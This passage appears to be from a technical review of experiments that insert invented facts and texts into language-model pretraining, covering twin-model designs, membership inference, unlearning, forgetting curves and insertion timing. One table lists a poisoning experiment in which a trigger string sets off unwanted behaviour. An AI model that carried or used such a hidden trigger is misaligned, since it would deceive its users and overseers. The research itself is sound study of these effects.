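The ELLie result came from a flaw in the design. Many ELLie examples share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Random assignment put some of them in the zero-copy group and their near-duplicates in groups with many copies, so the model had trained on part of the text of some supposedly unseen examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unusable for studying dilution. Comparing examples only within the perturbed model would have understated the effect of training on them and hidden the problem.

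Results on WinoGrande show that spillover can also do harm. The benchmark's sentences come in pairs, in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair they used. The models did worse on the missing partners than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, presumably because they had memorised the inserted sentence's answer, which was wrong for its partner.

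For Quillmere, related documents should go into the same dose group. To compare facts at different doses, an experimenter would do better to invent several unrelated companies and assign each a dose than to vary the dose between facts about a single company.

### Ten experiments in one run

If insertions barely affect each other, several research groups can share the cost of a run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and conducted ten experiments during that run. The experiments together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

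| Experiment | Tokens changed | What it adds or alters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Texts about invented entities |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Generated school-level problems |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Test questions with their answers |
| Memorisation patterns | 246 million | Dialogues that end in a secret string of tokens |
| Verbatim memorisation | 1.1 billion | Edits that keep certain passages from appearing word for word |
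| Watermarks | 210 million | Random noise in the model's numerical representation of the tokens |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Conversations in which a trigger string sets off unwanted behaviour |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Batches from an unused part of the corpus |
| MUSE-News | 152 million | News articles for unlearning research |
| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Ordinary text from an unused part of the corpus |

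Bordt and Pawelczyk reused Ai2's open OLMo-2-1B run for most of the untouched twin. They trained their own model with the same architecture, starting weights and batches, apart from their own changes. They followed Ai2's learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps and lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the twin, they took Ai2's checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it through the same final 10,000 steps without any experiments. Anyone inserting documents into an open run from the start can do the same.

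The twin runs stayed close. Their training losses rose and fell together from batch to batch, and their final losses on text not used in training were 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment touched, their accuracies were 55.15% and 55.51%, respectively. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the 0.36-point gap could easily be chance.

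Replacing 0.09% of the data with maths problems significantly improved the model's accuracy on such problems, including some that needed more steps than any in the training data. Benchmark questions that appeared four times raised accuracy by about one percentage point over comparable unseen questions, and 144 appearances raised it by 19 points. In the knowledge experiment, a program checked the model every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often the invented facts appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Because the adjustments depended on the model's progress, this result shows that adjusting the frequency during training can work, but not what any fixed frequency would have done.

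All of this is convincing only if the experiments didn't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence formally. Let Yᵢ be the measured outcome of experiment i, and let the superscript list the experiments included in the run. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ^{i} has the same distribution as Yᵢ^({i} ∪ T), for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments.

The maths result should be the same whether the run adds only the maths problems or also includes poisoned conversations and watermarks. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so nobody can check this by training a model on every combination.

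Bordt and Pawelczyk used short runs instead. They took Ai2's checkpoint from step 100,000 and trained it for 100 steps with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the tokens, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome. The diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and a large number off the diagonal suggests that one experiment interferes with another. The final row shows the results of inserting all the data at once.

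To check that the method could detect interference, the researchers applied it to benchmarks that were likely to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks affected each other. In the experiments themselves, training on the maths problems raised maths accuracy by 45.4 points but had no significant effect on any other outcome. None of the other experiments significantly affected another's outcome either. Results were similar at a later checkpoint and in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

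To decide what counted as significant, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a checkpoint for 2,000 steps on ordinary data and measured every outcome every 100 steps. They made the noise band twice as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest values. The band is a valid 95% interval only if the 20 measurements are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights. It also reflects only fluctuation within one run and leaves out seed noise. For seed noise, they cite van der Wal and colleagues, who varied the starting weights and data order across fifty pretraining runs, and they interpret the results as showing that pretraining is surprisingly stable. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that a single pair of runs is too noisy to detect the effect of one document, because stability here refers to a model's overall behaviour.

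A more basic weakness of the short runs is that interference might take longer than 100 steps to develop. They also can't be used for experiments that depend on keeping text out of the whole run. Bordt and Pawelczyk left out the verbatim memorisation experiment because the checkpoint had already been trained on the passages that were supposed to be missing.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings in the shared run. This is reassuring, but the findings are mostly qualitative, such as which kind of secret string a model memorises most easily. The contamination effects were smaller than in the original study. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute this to forgetting, but the model and training length also differed, so a small amount of interference is still possible. They advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large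 share of the data. Two sets of documents about how an assistant should treat its users would probably need separate runs, while documents about two fictional companies in different trades could probably share one.

### Testing methods on the twins

Wei and colleagues used Hubble to test membership inference, which means working out from a model whether a given text was in its training data. An earlier benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as the texts a model had seen and new ones as the texts it hadn't. Methods could do well on it just by using dates as clues. Hubble's random assignment removes clues of this kind.

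The simplest method computes the model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random inserted text above a random text with zero copies. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the simple loss method on models trained with 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
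|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 8B perturbed | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Book passages, 8B standard | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| Book passages, 1B perturbed | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Biographies, 8B perturbed | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, 8B standard | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| Biographies, 1B perturbed | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |

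The standard model saw none of these texts, so its scores differ from 0.5 only because some groups happen to contain easier texts. For book passages with one copy, the perturbed model scores 0.539 and the standard model 0.522, so more than half of the perturbed model's apparent membership signal (its excess over 0.5) has nothing to do with training on those passages. At 16 copies, the difference between the twins is far too large to be explained by easier texts. The table also shows the effect of model size. At 64 copies, the method separates book passages almost perfectly in the larger model but scores only 0.730 in the smaller one.

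More refined methods than plain loss helped most when there were few copies. Min-K%++, which focuses on the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability, scored 0.731 for MMLU questions with four copies, compared with 0.628 for plain loss. With 256 copies, it scored slightly lower than plain loss.

In the larger model, loss alone is enough to identify texts inserted 64 or more times, so an interpretability method that also identifies them has demonstrated very little. At four copies, loss is a poor guide, and a method that succeeded there would demonstrate much more.

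Unlearning methods try to remove chosen content from a trained model without damaging the rest. They are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without the content. Hubble's standard twin provides that baseline. Wei and colleagues took the texts with 256 copies, marked half for removal and kept the other half as near neighbours that the model should retain. An ideal method would lower the perturbed 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the marked texts to those of its standard twin and leave all its other scores unchanged.

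Wei and colleagues tried three methods under a range of settings, on book passages and on biographies, and none reached the target. Every method weakened the model on the marked texts, but also on neighbouring texts that should have stayed and on texts it had never seen. SatImp, which changes how much each token counts in the loss, came closest. They conclude that current methods remove knowledge about a whole type of text instead of the selected examples. Without the retained half for comparison, the drop on the marked texts could have been mistaken for success.

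### What the twins can't reveal

In all of these tests, the experimenter knows which data caused a difference between the models, but not where in the network the difference lies. One model might store Quillmere's founding date in a few units of a single layer, while another might spread it over twenty layers. If both answer "1974" with the same probability, they get the same score and differ from their standard twins by the same amount.

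Subtracting one twin's weights from the other's is unlikely to show what a particular inserted document caused. When an experimenter fine-tunes a finished model, the change in its weights comes entirely from the fine-tuning. Twins from a full pretraining run have diverged over tens of thousands of steps. In Hubble, they differ because of all the insertions together, so the part due to any one biography would be very hard to pick out.

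Wei and colleagues built the models with interpretability in mind. They gave them separate matrices for reading in tokens and for predicting them. This suits the logit lens, which applies the prediction matrix to intermediate layers to show which token the model would predict at that point. They also suggest using the random biographies to test whether knowledge is stored in particular weights, but in their experiments they measure only what the models output.

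Twins can still show that a claim about where a model stores a fact is wrong. Suppose a method attributes Quillmere's founding date to certain units in layer 12. The method should find no such units in the standard twin, and its signal should be stronger for companies with a higher dose. Disabling the units should lower the score on Quillmere to the standard twin's level without affecting the scores on other inserted companies. Failing any of these checks is evidence against the claim.

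Passing these tests is only indirect support. RMU, one of the unlearning methods, changed only layers 5 to 7 of a 36-layer model, and the model became worse at predicting the marked passages. The passages might have been stored in those layers, or they might have been stored elsewhere and the change disrupted the signals that later layers needed to retrieve them.

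## How does a model learn an inserted fact, and how fast does it forget it?

A model learns an inserted fact gradually. Each time a training batch contains the fact, the model gives it a somewhat higher probability, but much of that gain disappears as training continues on ordinary text. The gains accumulate only if the model sees the fact again before they have disappeared. Comparing twin models after training shows only the end result, so the best evidence of how this process unfolds comes from models that researchers tested throughout training.

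### What one exposure does

Chang and colleagues first measured how a model learns and forgets inserted facts in 2024, in their resumed OLMo runs with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the *Fictional Knowledge* passages into three groups of 40. Passages in the first group appeared once, those in the second appeared ten times verbatim, and those in the third appeared in ten different wordings. At every step, they measured the log probability of the missing phrase in each probe. Some probes repeated a sentence, some reworded one, and others combined several.

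They defined three quantities. Let ℓ(q, t) be the log probability that the model gives to the missing phrase of probe q at training step t, and let tᵢ be the step of the i-th exposure. The **local acquisition maximum** is the step at which this log probability peaks shortly after an exposure:

t_LAM(q, i) = the step t with the highest ℓ(q, t), where tᵢ < t ≤ tᵢ + 50

The 50-step window allows for the optimizer's momentum. **Effectivity** is the size of the gain from one exposure:

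E(q, i) = ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, i)) − ℓ(q, tᵢ)

**Retainability** is the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. If N is the number of exposures and t_pre is the step just before the first one, then

R(q, t) = [ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, N) + t) − ℓ(q, t_pre)] / [ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, N)) − ℓ(q, t_pre)]

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it started.

Suppose a probe ends with "Dunholt", and the log probability of that word is −9 before the first Quillmere passage. It is −4.9 just before the tenth passage, peaks at −4 and falls to −7 a thousand steps later. The effectivity of the tenth exposure is 0.9, and the retainability after a thousand steps is (−7 + 9) / (−4 + 9) = 0.4. The probability itself rose from 0.01% to 1.8% and fell back to 0.09%, so a model can retain 40% of the gain in log probability and still be very unlikely to produce the answer.

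In the real runs, when a passage was repeated, the log probability jumped after every exposure and then sank until the next one, but it rose overall. The gains were largest for exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for combinations. The first exposure had the largest effect, and the effects of later ones were roughly constant.

Ten verbatim copies raised the log probability more than ten different wordings did, on all three kinds of probe. But the gains from verbatim copies faded faster, and the two groups had reached similar levels by the end of the measurement. When the wording varied, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones.

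### The forgetting curve

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, retainability falls in a nearly straight line. Chang and colleagues describe the line by its slope a, the decay constant:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The straight line explained more than 80% of the variance for exact and reworded sentences and more than 65% for combinations. These are the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, where a larger number means faster forgetting:

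| Exposures | Probe | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten verbatim copies | Exact sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Reworded sentence | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ten different wordings | Exact sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| | Reworded sentence | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

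Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their other results imply that it is 10. For verbatim copies and exact sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, they estimate that the line reaches zero when the logarithm of the number of further training tokens is 11.02. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. The slope also fits base 10. A line that loses 0.25 with each tenfold increase in tokens falls from 1 to 0 over a 10,000-fold increase, which here runs from 2.5 steps, right after the peak, to 25,000.

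The model therefore loses a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, and another between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The same calculation for varied wordings uses a slope of 0.21 and a zero point of about 56,000 steps:

| Steps since the peak | Gain remaining, verbatim copies | Gain remaining, different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 79% |
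| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the injections ended.

They call this decline a power law, but that is the wrong name for a line that is straight against log t. Such a line eventually reaches zero. In a power law, R is proportional to t raised to a negative exponent, so it is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, and it never reaches zero. Whether a model ever completely forgets a fact therefore depends on which curve is right. The two are hard to tell apart over the measured range, but a power law that passes through the same 60% at step 100 and 35% at step 1,000 would still leave about 16% of the gain at step 25,000, where the logarithmic line leaves nothing.

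The baseline also adds uncertainty, because Chang and colleagues compared each probe's score with its own score before the first exposure, not with that of an identical model trained without the inserted facts. If the model became better or worse at predicting stiff encyclopedia prose in general over those 2,500 steps, that change would count as retention or forgetting.

### More training, larger models and larger batches

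Chang and colleagues found that a model that had read 1.5 trillion tokens picked up new facts no faster than one that had read 170 billion. Effectivity was about the same at all three checkpoints, for both model sizes and every way of presenting the passages. It was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model when the two were compared at 500 billion tokens with the same initial learning rate.

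The learning rate fell by almost two thirds between the early and late 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, which could have hidden a real improvement in effectivity. Chang and colleagues retrained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, with a smaller batch to save compute. Effectivity still didn't rise with further pretraining, and the late checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly. For verbatim copies and exact sentences, the decay constants were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35 from early to late, so if anything the late checkpoint forgot slightly faster. The late model probably seemed to retain facts longer because its learning rate was lower, so each training step changed the weights less.

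The comparison doesn't cover the start of pretraining. At 168 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model's log probabilities fluctuated so much that a straight line fitted most of them poorly. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some pretraining before it can learn facts steadily, and that smaller models may need more.

A side experiment used 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048 and kept each checkpoint's usual learning rate. Each passage then made up a sixteen times larger share of its batch, and each exposure had a larger effect. Forgetting was generally faster too, especially for combinations. An experimenter who tests Quillmere documents with a small batch could therefore see faster learning, and then faster forgetting, than the full run will produce.

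The small-batch runs also weaken the evidence that varied wording protects against forgetting. At 500 billion tokens, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.31 whether the model saw verbatim copies or different wordings. In the 1-billion-parameter model with the normal batch, it was slightly higher with different wordings (0.26) than with verbatim copies (0.24). The benefit in the table above may be specific to the larger model and batch, and even there it is small for reworded sentences.

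### How often must a fact appear?

If gains disappear completely after a certain interval, they can't accumulate for a fact that appears less often than that, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold and use it to explain why language models learn little about rarely mentioned subjects. They also suggest that larger and more varied corpora help because more facts appear often enough for gains to accumulate, not because the model learns faster.

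The fitted line reaches zero at 105 billion tokens, which gives a rough estimate of the threshold. With that threshold, a fact would need at least 57 evenly spaced appearances to accumulate in a run as long as Olmo 3 7B's 5.93 trillion tokens. If 20,000 Quillmere documents mention the founding date, it appears about every 300 million tokens, well within the threshold. The model would completely forget a detail that only one document mentions, unless that document came near the end of the run.

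These estimates are very loose. They range from 13 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model to more than a trillion for the larger model at its late checkpoint, and all are extrapolated from measurements over about 6 billion tokens. Because the lines are fitted on a logarithmic scale, a small error in the slope greatly changes where they reach zero. Chang and colleagues fitted them after ten exposures in quick succession, while a rare fact gets one exposure at a time. They acknowledge that the true threshold may differ from the fitted one and will vary between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the corpus. If forgetting follows a true power law, there is no hard threshold, although the model would still learn very rare facts too slowly to matter.

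A smaller batch lowers the estimated threshold in tokens, mostly because each step holds fewer tokens. With 128 sequences per batch, each step holds a sixteenth as many tokens, and the estimate at 500 billion tokens falls from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Measured in steps, the estimate falls from about 25,000 to 11,000.

### What later work has confirmed and corrected

Work from 2026 supports the general shape of the curve. In *FOREVER* (2026), where models learn a series of tasks, the average loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster per step at first than later. Wei and colleagues also studied Hubble models that received their insertions during only one quarter of training. Memorisation of Wikipedia passages and paraphrase pairs peaked when the insertions ended and then declined, even though each had 256 copies.

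*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted single copies of documents into OLMo 2 training runs and compared the model with a control that had not seen them but trained on identical data after each copy. The 2024 experiment had no such control. At intermediate checkpoints, detectability peaked clearly after each copy and then declined. This forgetting was not visible in the finished model, where documents from early in the run were about as detectable as later ones, despite some 45 billion tokens of further training. The latest copies had little time to fade, but they were also inserted when the learning rate was low, and the final measurement could not separate these two effects.

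For the earliest copies, 21% of the peak survived to the end. This is an upper bound because checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first reading came on average about 500 updates after the copy, when the fastest forgetting was already over. The 2024 line falls by a similar proportion, from 43% at 500 steps after the peak to 9% at 45 billion tokens, which leaves about a fifth of the first reading. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the dose and training set-up differ, but it suggests that the line is roughly right well beyond the range in which Chang and colleagues measured it.

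*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to recall the identifiers of web pages and found that forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates over all later steps. The main correction to forgetting curves is therefore to put this sum on the horizontal axis. In one training round, models retained pages followed by 5,900 steps at a very low learning rate just as well as pages from near the end of the round. This matches the constant-rate check from 2024 and makes it more precise.

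The same runs narrow down the cause of forgetting. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and could erase old information by itself. *Octen-WebGR* used none, so its forgetting must have come from later updates overwriting earlier ones. Page identifiers are more like random strings than facts in prose, so the exact relationship may not carry over to such facts. Still, a forgetting rate measured in steps is hard to interpret without the learning-rate schedule, and a plan for Olmo 3 shouldn't use the first OLMo's decay constants without adjustment.

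### Which facts last

The curves above are averages over many facts, and the kind of fact seems to matter a lot. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a small dataset called Outlandish around five absurd claims. One is that mammals come from Uranus and arrived on Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each claim has four or five unusual keywords, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet". A mundane version of each claim uses the same keywords in sensible sentences, and a jumbled version scrambles the claim's words.

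Sun and colleagues inserted these texts while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on instructions and answers. They then checked how many of the keywords the model could predict. After training on an absurd claim 200 times in different wordings, the model could still predict its keywords 10,000 steps later. After only ten exposures, forgetting was rapid at first and then levelled off, and the model could still predict some keywords. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. When an absurd claim appeared only once every 1,200 steps, the model still eventually learned to predict every keyword.

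The most durable facts may lie between what a model already expects and pure noise. Training on the absurd claims and ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relationship. Fine-tuning may have left the memory intact because it hardly touched the same combination of weights. The memory also depended on relatively few large changes. It survived when Sun and colleagues removed the smallest 90% of the changes from training on the claim, but vanished when they removed the largest 20%.

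The retention figures can't be compared step for step with OLMo's, which look far worse, because the batches were much smaller. Most of the PaLM runs had two samples per batch, one of which was the inserted claim whenever it appeared. Ten thousand such steps contain 20,000 samples, about as many sequences as ten OLMo batches. Tests on a smaller model used batches of up to 32, still far smaller than OLMo's. Outlandish is therefore better evidence about the ranking of fact types than about how long a model would retain a fact during pretraining, and even the ranking is tentative because it rests on only five claims.

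Absurd claims also leaked into unrelated answers. After learning that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, the model also gave "79" when asked for a mammal's running speed. The mundane and jumbled versions caused much less leakage. A durable absurd fact is therefore a poor choice for a model organism that should behave normally on other subjects.

It is hard to say how long a model would retain facts about Quillmere compared with the absurd claims or the mundane text. A small lens company founded in 1974 contradicts nothing the model has learned, and contradiction seemed to help preserve the absurd claims. But "Dunholt" is also less predictable than the ordinary words in a mundane text. An experimenter could test this easily by inventing several companies, adding a few strange details to one of them, and comparing how long the model retains each.

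### Which facts the model can use

All the forgetting curves so far measure how well a model predicts certain words, but a model can predict a sentence well without being able to answer a user's question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this difference in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models on invented biographies. They found that a model must see a fact in varied forms during pretraining before it can reliably answer questions about it. Their models were far smaller than current ones and were not trained on ordinary web text, which could have taught them how people ask about biographies.

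Wei and colleagues tested the idea on a more realistic scale in 2025. They trained two more Hubble models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Each time an invented biography appeared in the training data, it was paraphrased differently rather than copied exactly. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program rejected any that left out one of the person's details.

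When the test supplied the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the right detail every time, compared with 89% of the time for the model trained on paraphrases. When the test supplied only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model recovered more details at high doses. Exact copies had taught the model to continue a familiar text, while paraphrases had tied the details more closely to the name. The advantage of paraphrases also depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on them could not write out the details at all.

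Both models did no better than guessing on MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of those questions with the correct answers. The exam may explain this result better than the paraphrasing does, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the paraphrases scored only 28% at this stage and could barely handle the format.

A neat list of facts also seems to be a poor way to teach them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either the structured fact sheets behind *FictionalQA* or the documents based on those sheets. The model memorised the sheets almost perfectly, yet they improved its multiple-choice accuracy less than the documents did. The comparison is imperfect because there were only about 66 sheets and the model saw each one far more often than each document. Results on held-out events also showed that part of the gain from documents came from learning what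 such fiction is like. Still, like the Hubble runs, the result suggests that perfect recall of a text is weak evidence of usable knowledge.

How well a model retains a fact can depend more on how it is taught later facts than on how it learned the original. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact and then ten others in sequence, using either a repeated statement or varied examples each time. How the model had learned the original fact made little difference to retention. With varied examples for the ten later facts, the model retained 44% or 48% of the original facts, depending on how it had learned them. With repeated statements for the later facts, retention was 38 percentage points lower on average.

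These experiments used low-rank adapters on a finished model, with no pretraining text between the facts. An ordinary corpus is varied, so it probably resembles the gentler condition. The risk is greater if an experimenter adds Quillmere first and then teaches the model about a second company by repeating a single template sentence.

The study also tracked the log probability of one standard statement for each fact while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned twenty facts in turn. The log probability often stayed above its original value after the model could no longer answer questions about the fact. By Chang and colleagues' measure, the model has partly retained such a fact, even though a user can't get it by asking. These cases are useful for testing interpretability methods because the experimenter knows that a trace of the fact remains and can check whether a method detects it when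 questioning the model does not. An experimenter can create them by saving checkpoints after the last exposure and testing each with the original sentence and a plain question.

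## Does it matter when in the run a fact is inserted?

Timing matters a great deal for facts. A model that trains on a fact only in the first quarter of pretraining has usually lost it by the end. If the same number of copies appear only in the last quarter, the model recalls the fact better than if they were spread throughout the run. Compared with a late insertion, an early one is followed by more training and happens when the learning rate is higher and the network has learned less. An experimenter needs to know which of these differences matters, because each calls for a different remedy.

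### Hubble's timing runs

Wei and colleagues provided the most direct comparison in 2025, when they trained six more Hubble models. Each has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with all its insertions falling within one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions were confined to a quarter, a text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps, compared with every 188 steps when the copies were spread across the whole run.

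A model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of the run showed no memorisation of them by the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model and could reproduce more of the text word for word. The results differed because memorisation declined after the insertions stopped. The first model learned the texts but lost them over the remaining three quarters of the run, whereas the second finished training when its memorisation was at its peak.

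Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive data early in the run so that the model forgets it. An experimenter who wants a fact to survive should do the opposite, but the timing runs can't show why this works. The learning rate in these runs rose to 4 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 5% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. From this schedule, one can work out how the insertion windows differ:

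| Insertion window | Average learning rate during insertion | Training steps still to come | Share of the run's summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 36,000 | 60% |
| Second quarter | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 24,000 | 25% |
| Third quarter | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 | 7% |
| Last quarter | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0% |

The learning rate in the last quarter averaged about a sixth of that in the first, so each exposure probably changed the weights less. The final model still remembered the texts inserted in that quarter best, so forgetting during later training outweighed any advantage that earlier texts gained from a higher learning rate.

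### How much training follows

Benchmark contamination is a convenient way to study the effect of later training, because the accuracy gap between inserted questions and comparable unseen ones shows how much the model still retains.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, first measured the gap in a model with 124 million parameters. They measured training length in units of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla scaling study. One unit is 2.5 billion tokens for this model. They inserted between 4 and 144 copies of each question during the second unit, then continued training on clean text. After one more unit, the model still did better on the inserted questions, however many copies it had seen. After five more, the gap had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies.

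The gap closed completely only when training continued on new text. When Bordt and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the insertions, the gap narrowed but settled above zero. Testing how long Quillmere's founding date lasts by looping over a small sample of the corpus will therefore give an overestimate.

The researchers then took intermediate checkpoints of first-generation OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks, and resumed pretraining. The larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, which made up 13% of the remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. Its accuracy on two of the benchmarks no longer differed significantly from the clean baseline, and on the other two it kept a gain of about 2 points.

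The smaller model's forgetting curve had nearly the same shape, but the larger model took 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much, which is also the ratio of their sizes. Two models are weak evidence for a scaling rule, but a trial run with a small model may well understate how long a fact lasts in a large one.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight-decay setting, then the fraction of an update from step t₁ that remains directly in the weights at step t₂ is

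w = (1 − γₜ₁₊₁λ)(1 − γₜ₁₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜ₂λ) ≈ exp(−λ · sum of the learning rates in between)

With weight decay λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the learning rate summed over 100,000 steps is 10, so about 37% of the update remains. This fraction depends on the summed learning rate, as forgetting did in *Octen-WebGR*, though weight decay was not involved there.

Bordt and colleagues tested the role of weight decay by continuing to train the small contaminated model with four weight-decay settings. Stronger decay led to faster forgetting, and in every case the model forgot faster than the formula alone predicts. They also found that models forget even without weight decay. The formula is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how long the direct effect of an insertion lasts. By this measure, almost nothing from the first 40% of OLMo 7B's run remained directly in its final weights.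 An early update can still matter indirectly, by influencing later updates.

Hubble's timing runs used λ = 0.1, so by the formula, between 35% and 53% of the first-quarter updates remained in the final weights. The model still stopped reciting the texts. Memory need not shrink in proportion to the update, but new updates probably overwrote the texts, and weight decay probably played a smaller part.

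Bordt and Pawelczyk also found, in their shared run from 2025, that they could detect watermarked text more reliably the later the model had trained on it.

One result complicates the advice to insert late. Bordt and colleagues studied models in which the copies of each question were placed at random across the whole run, and grouped the questions by average position. Questions with mostly early copies had the smallest effect on accuracy, as expected, but those with evenly spread copies had a larger effect than those with mostly late copies. In Hubble, however, inserting copies in the last quarter worked better than spreading them evenly. The settings differ, since Hubble's last-quarter texts had all their copies in that quarter, while the copies of "late" questions in Bordt and colleagues' 2024 models only leaned towards the end of the run. In both studies, concentrating copies near the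 start worked worst, but the results conflict on whether spreading them out is better than saving them for the end.

### Does a later network learn less readily?

The third possible cause is the network itself. In October 2024, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, argued that models become worse at learning new facts as pretraining goes on. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had described as a kind of memory. For an input x, such a layer computes

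FFN(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

K and V are weight matrices and f is a fixed non-linear function. Each row vᵢ of V is a "memory vector", and the coefficient cᵢ sets how much of it goes into the output. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over 2,000 sequences from OLMo's own training data and divided by the total, which gives each vector a share pᵢ. Knowledge entropy is

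H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

summed over all layers. It is high when the model draws on many vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few. With four vectors and equal shares of 0.25, a layer's entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). With shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.59.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily over the pretraining of OLMo 1B and 7B, in every layer but most in the last. The total change was small, since the 1B model's value stayed between roughly 143 and 144. Kim and colleagues think the decline matters because the gradient for a memory vector is proportional to its coefficient. If a few vectors have most of the weight, they also receive most of each update, so new facts keep overwriting the same vectors.

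To test this, they took OLMo 1B checkpoints from four points in the run and trained each on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, inserting passages from *Fictional Knowledge* during the training, some once and some in ten wordings. They measured the percentage improvement in the log probability of the missing phrases by the end of this training, and the drop in the model's average accuracy on six general benchmarks. With a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, later checkpoints improved less on the missing phrases and lost more accuracy on the benchmarks.

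This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, who found that effectivity, the immediate gain from an exposure, was about the same at every stage they tested. The results at other learning rates largely explain the difference:

| Peak learning rate | Measure | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain on invented facts | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
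| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain on invented facts | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | Gain on invented facts | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Loss on general benchmarks | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
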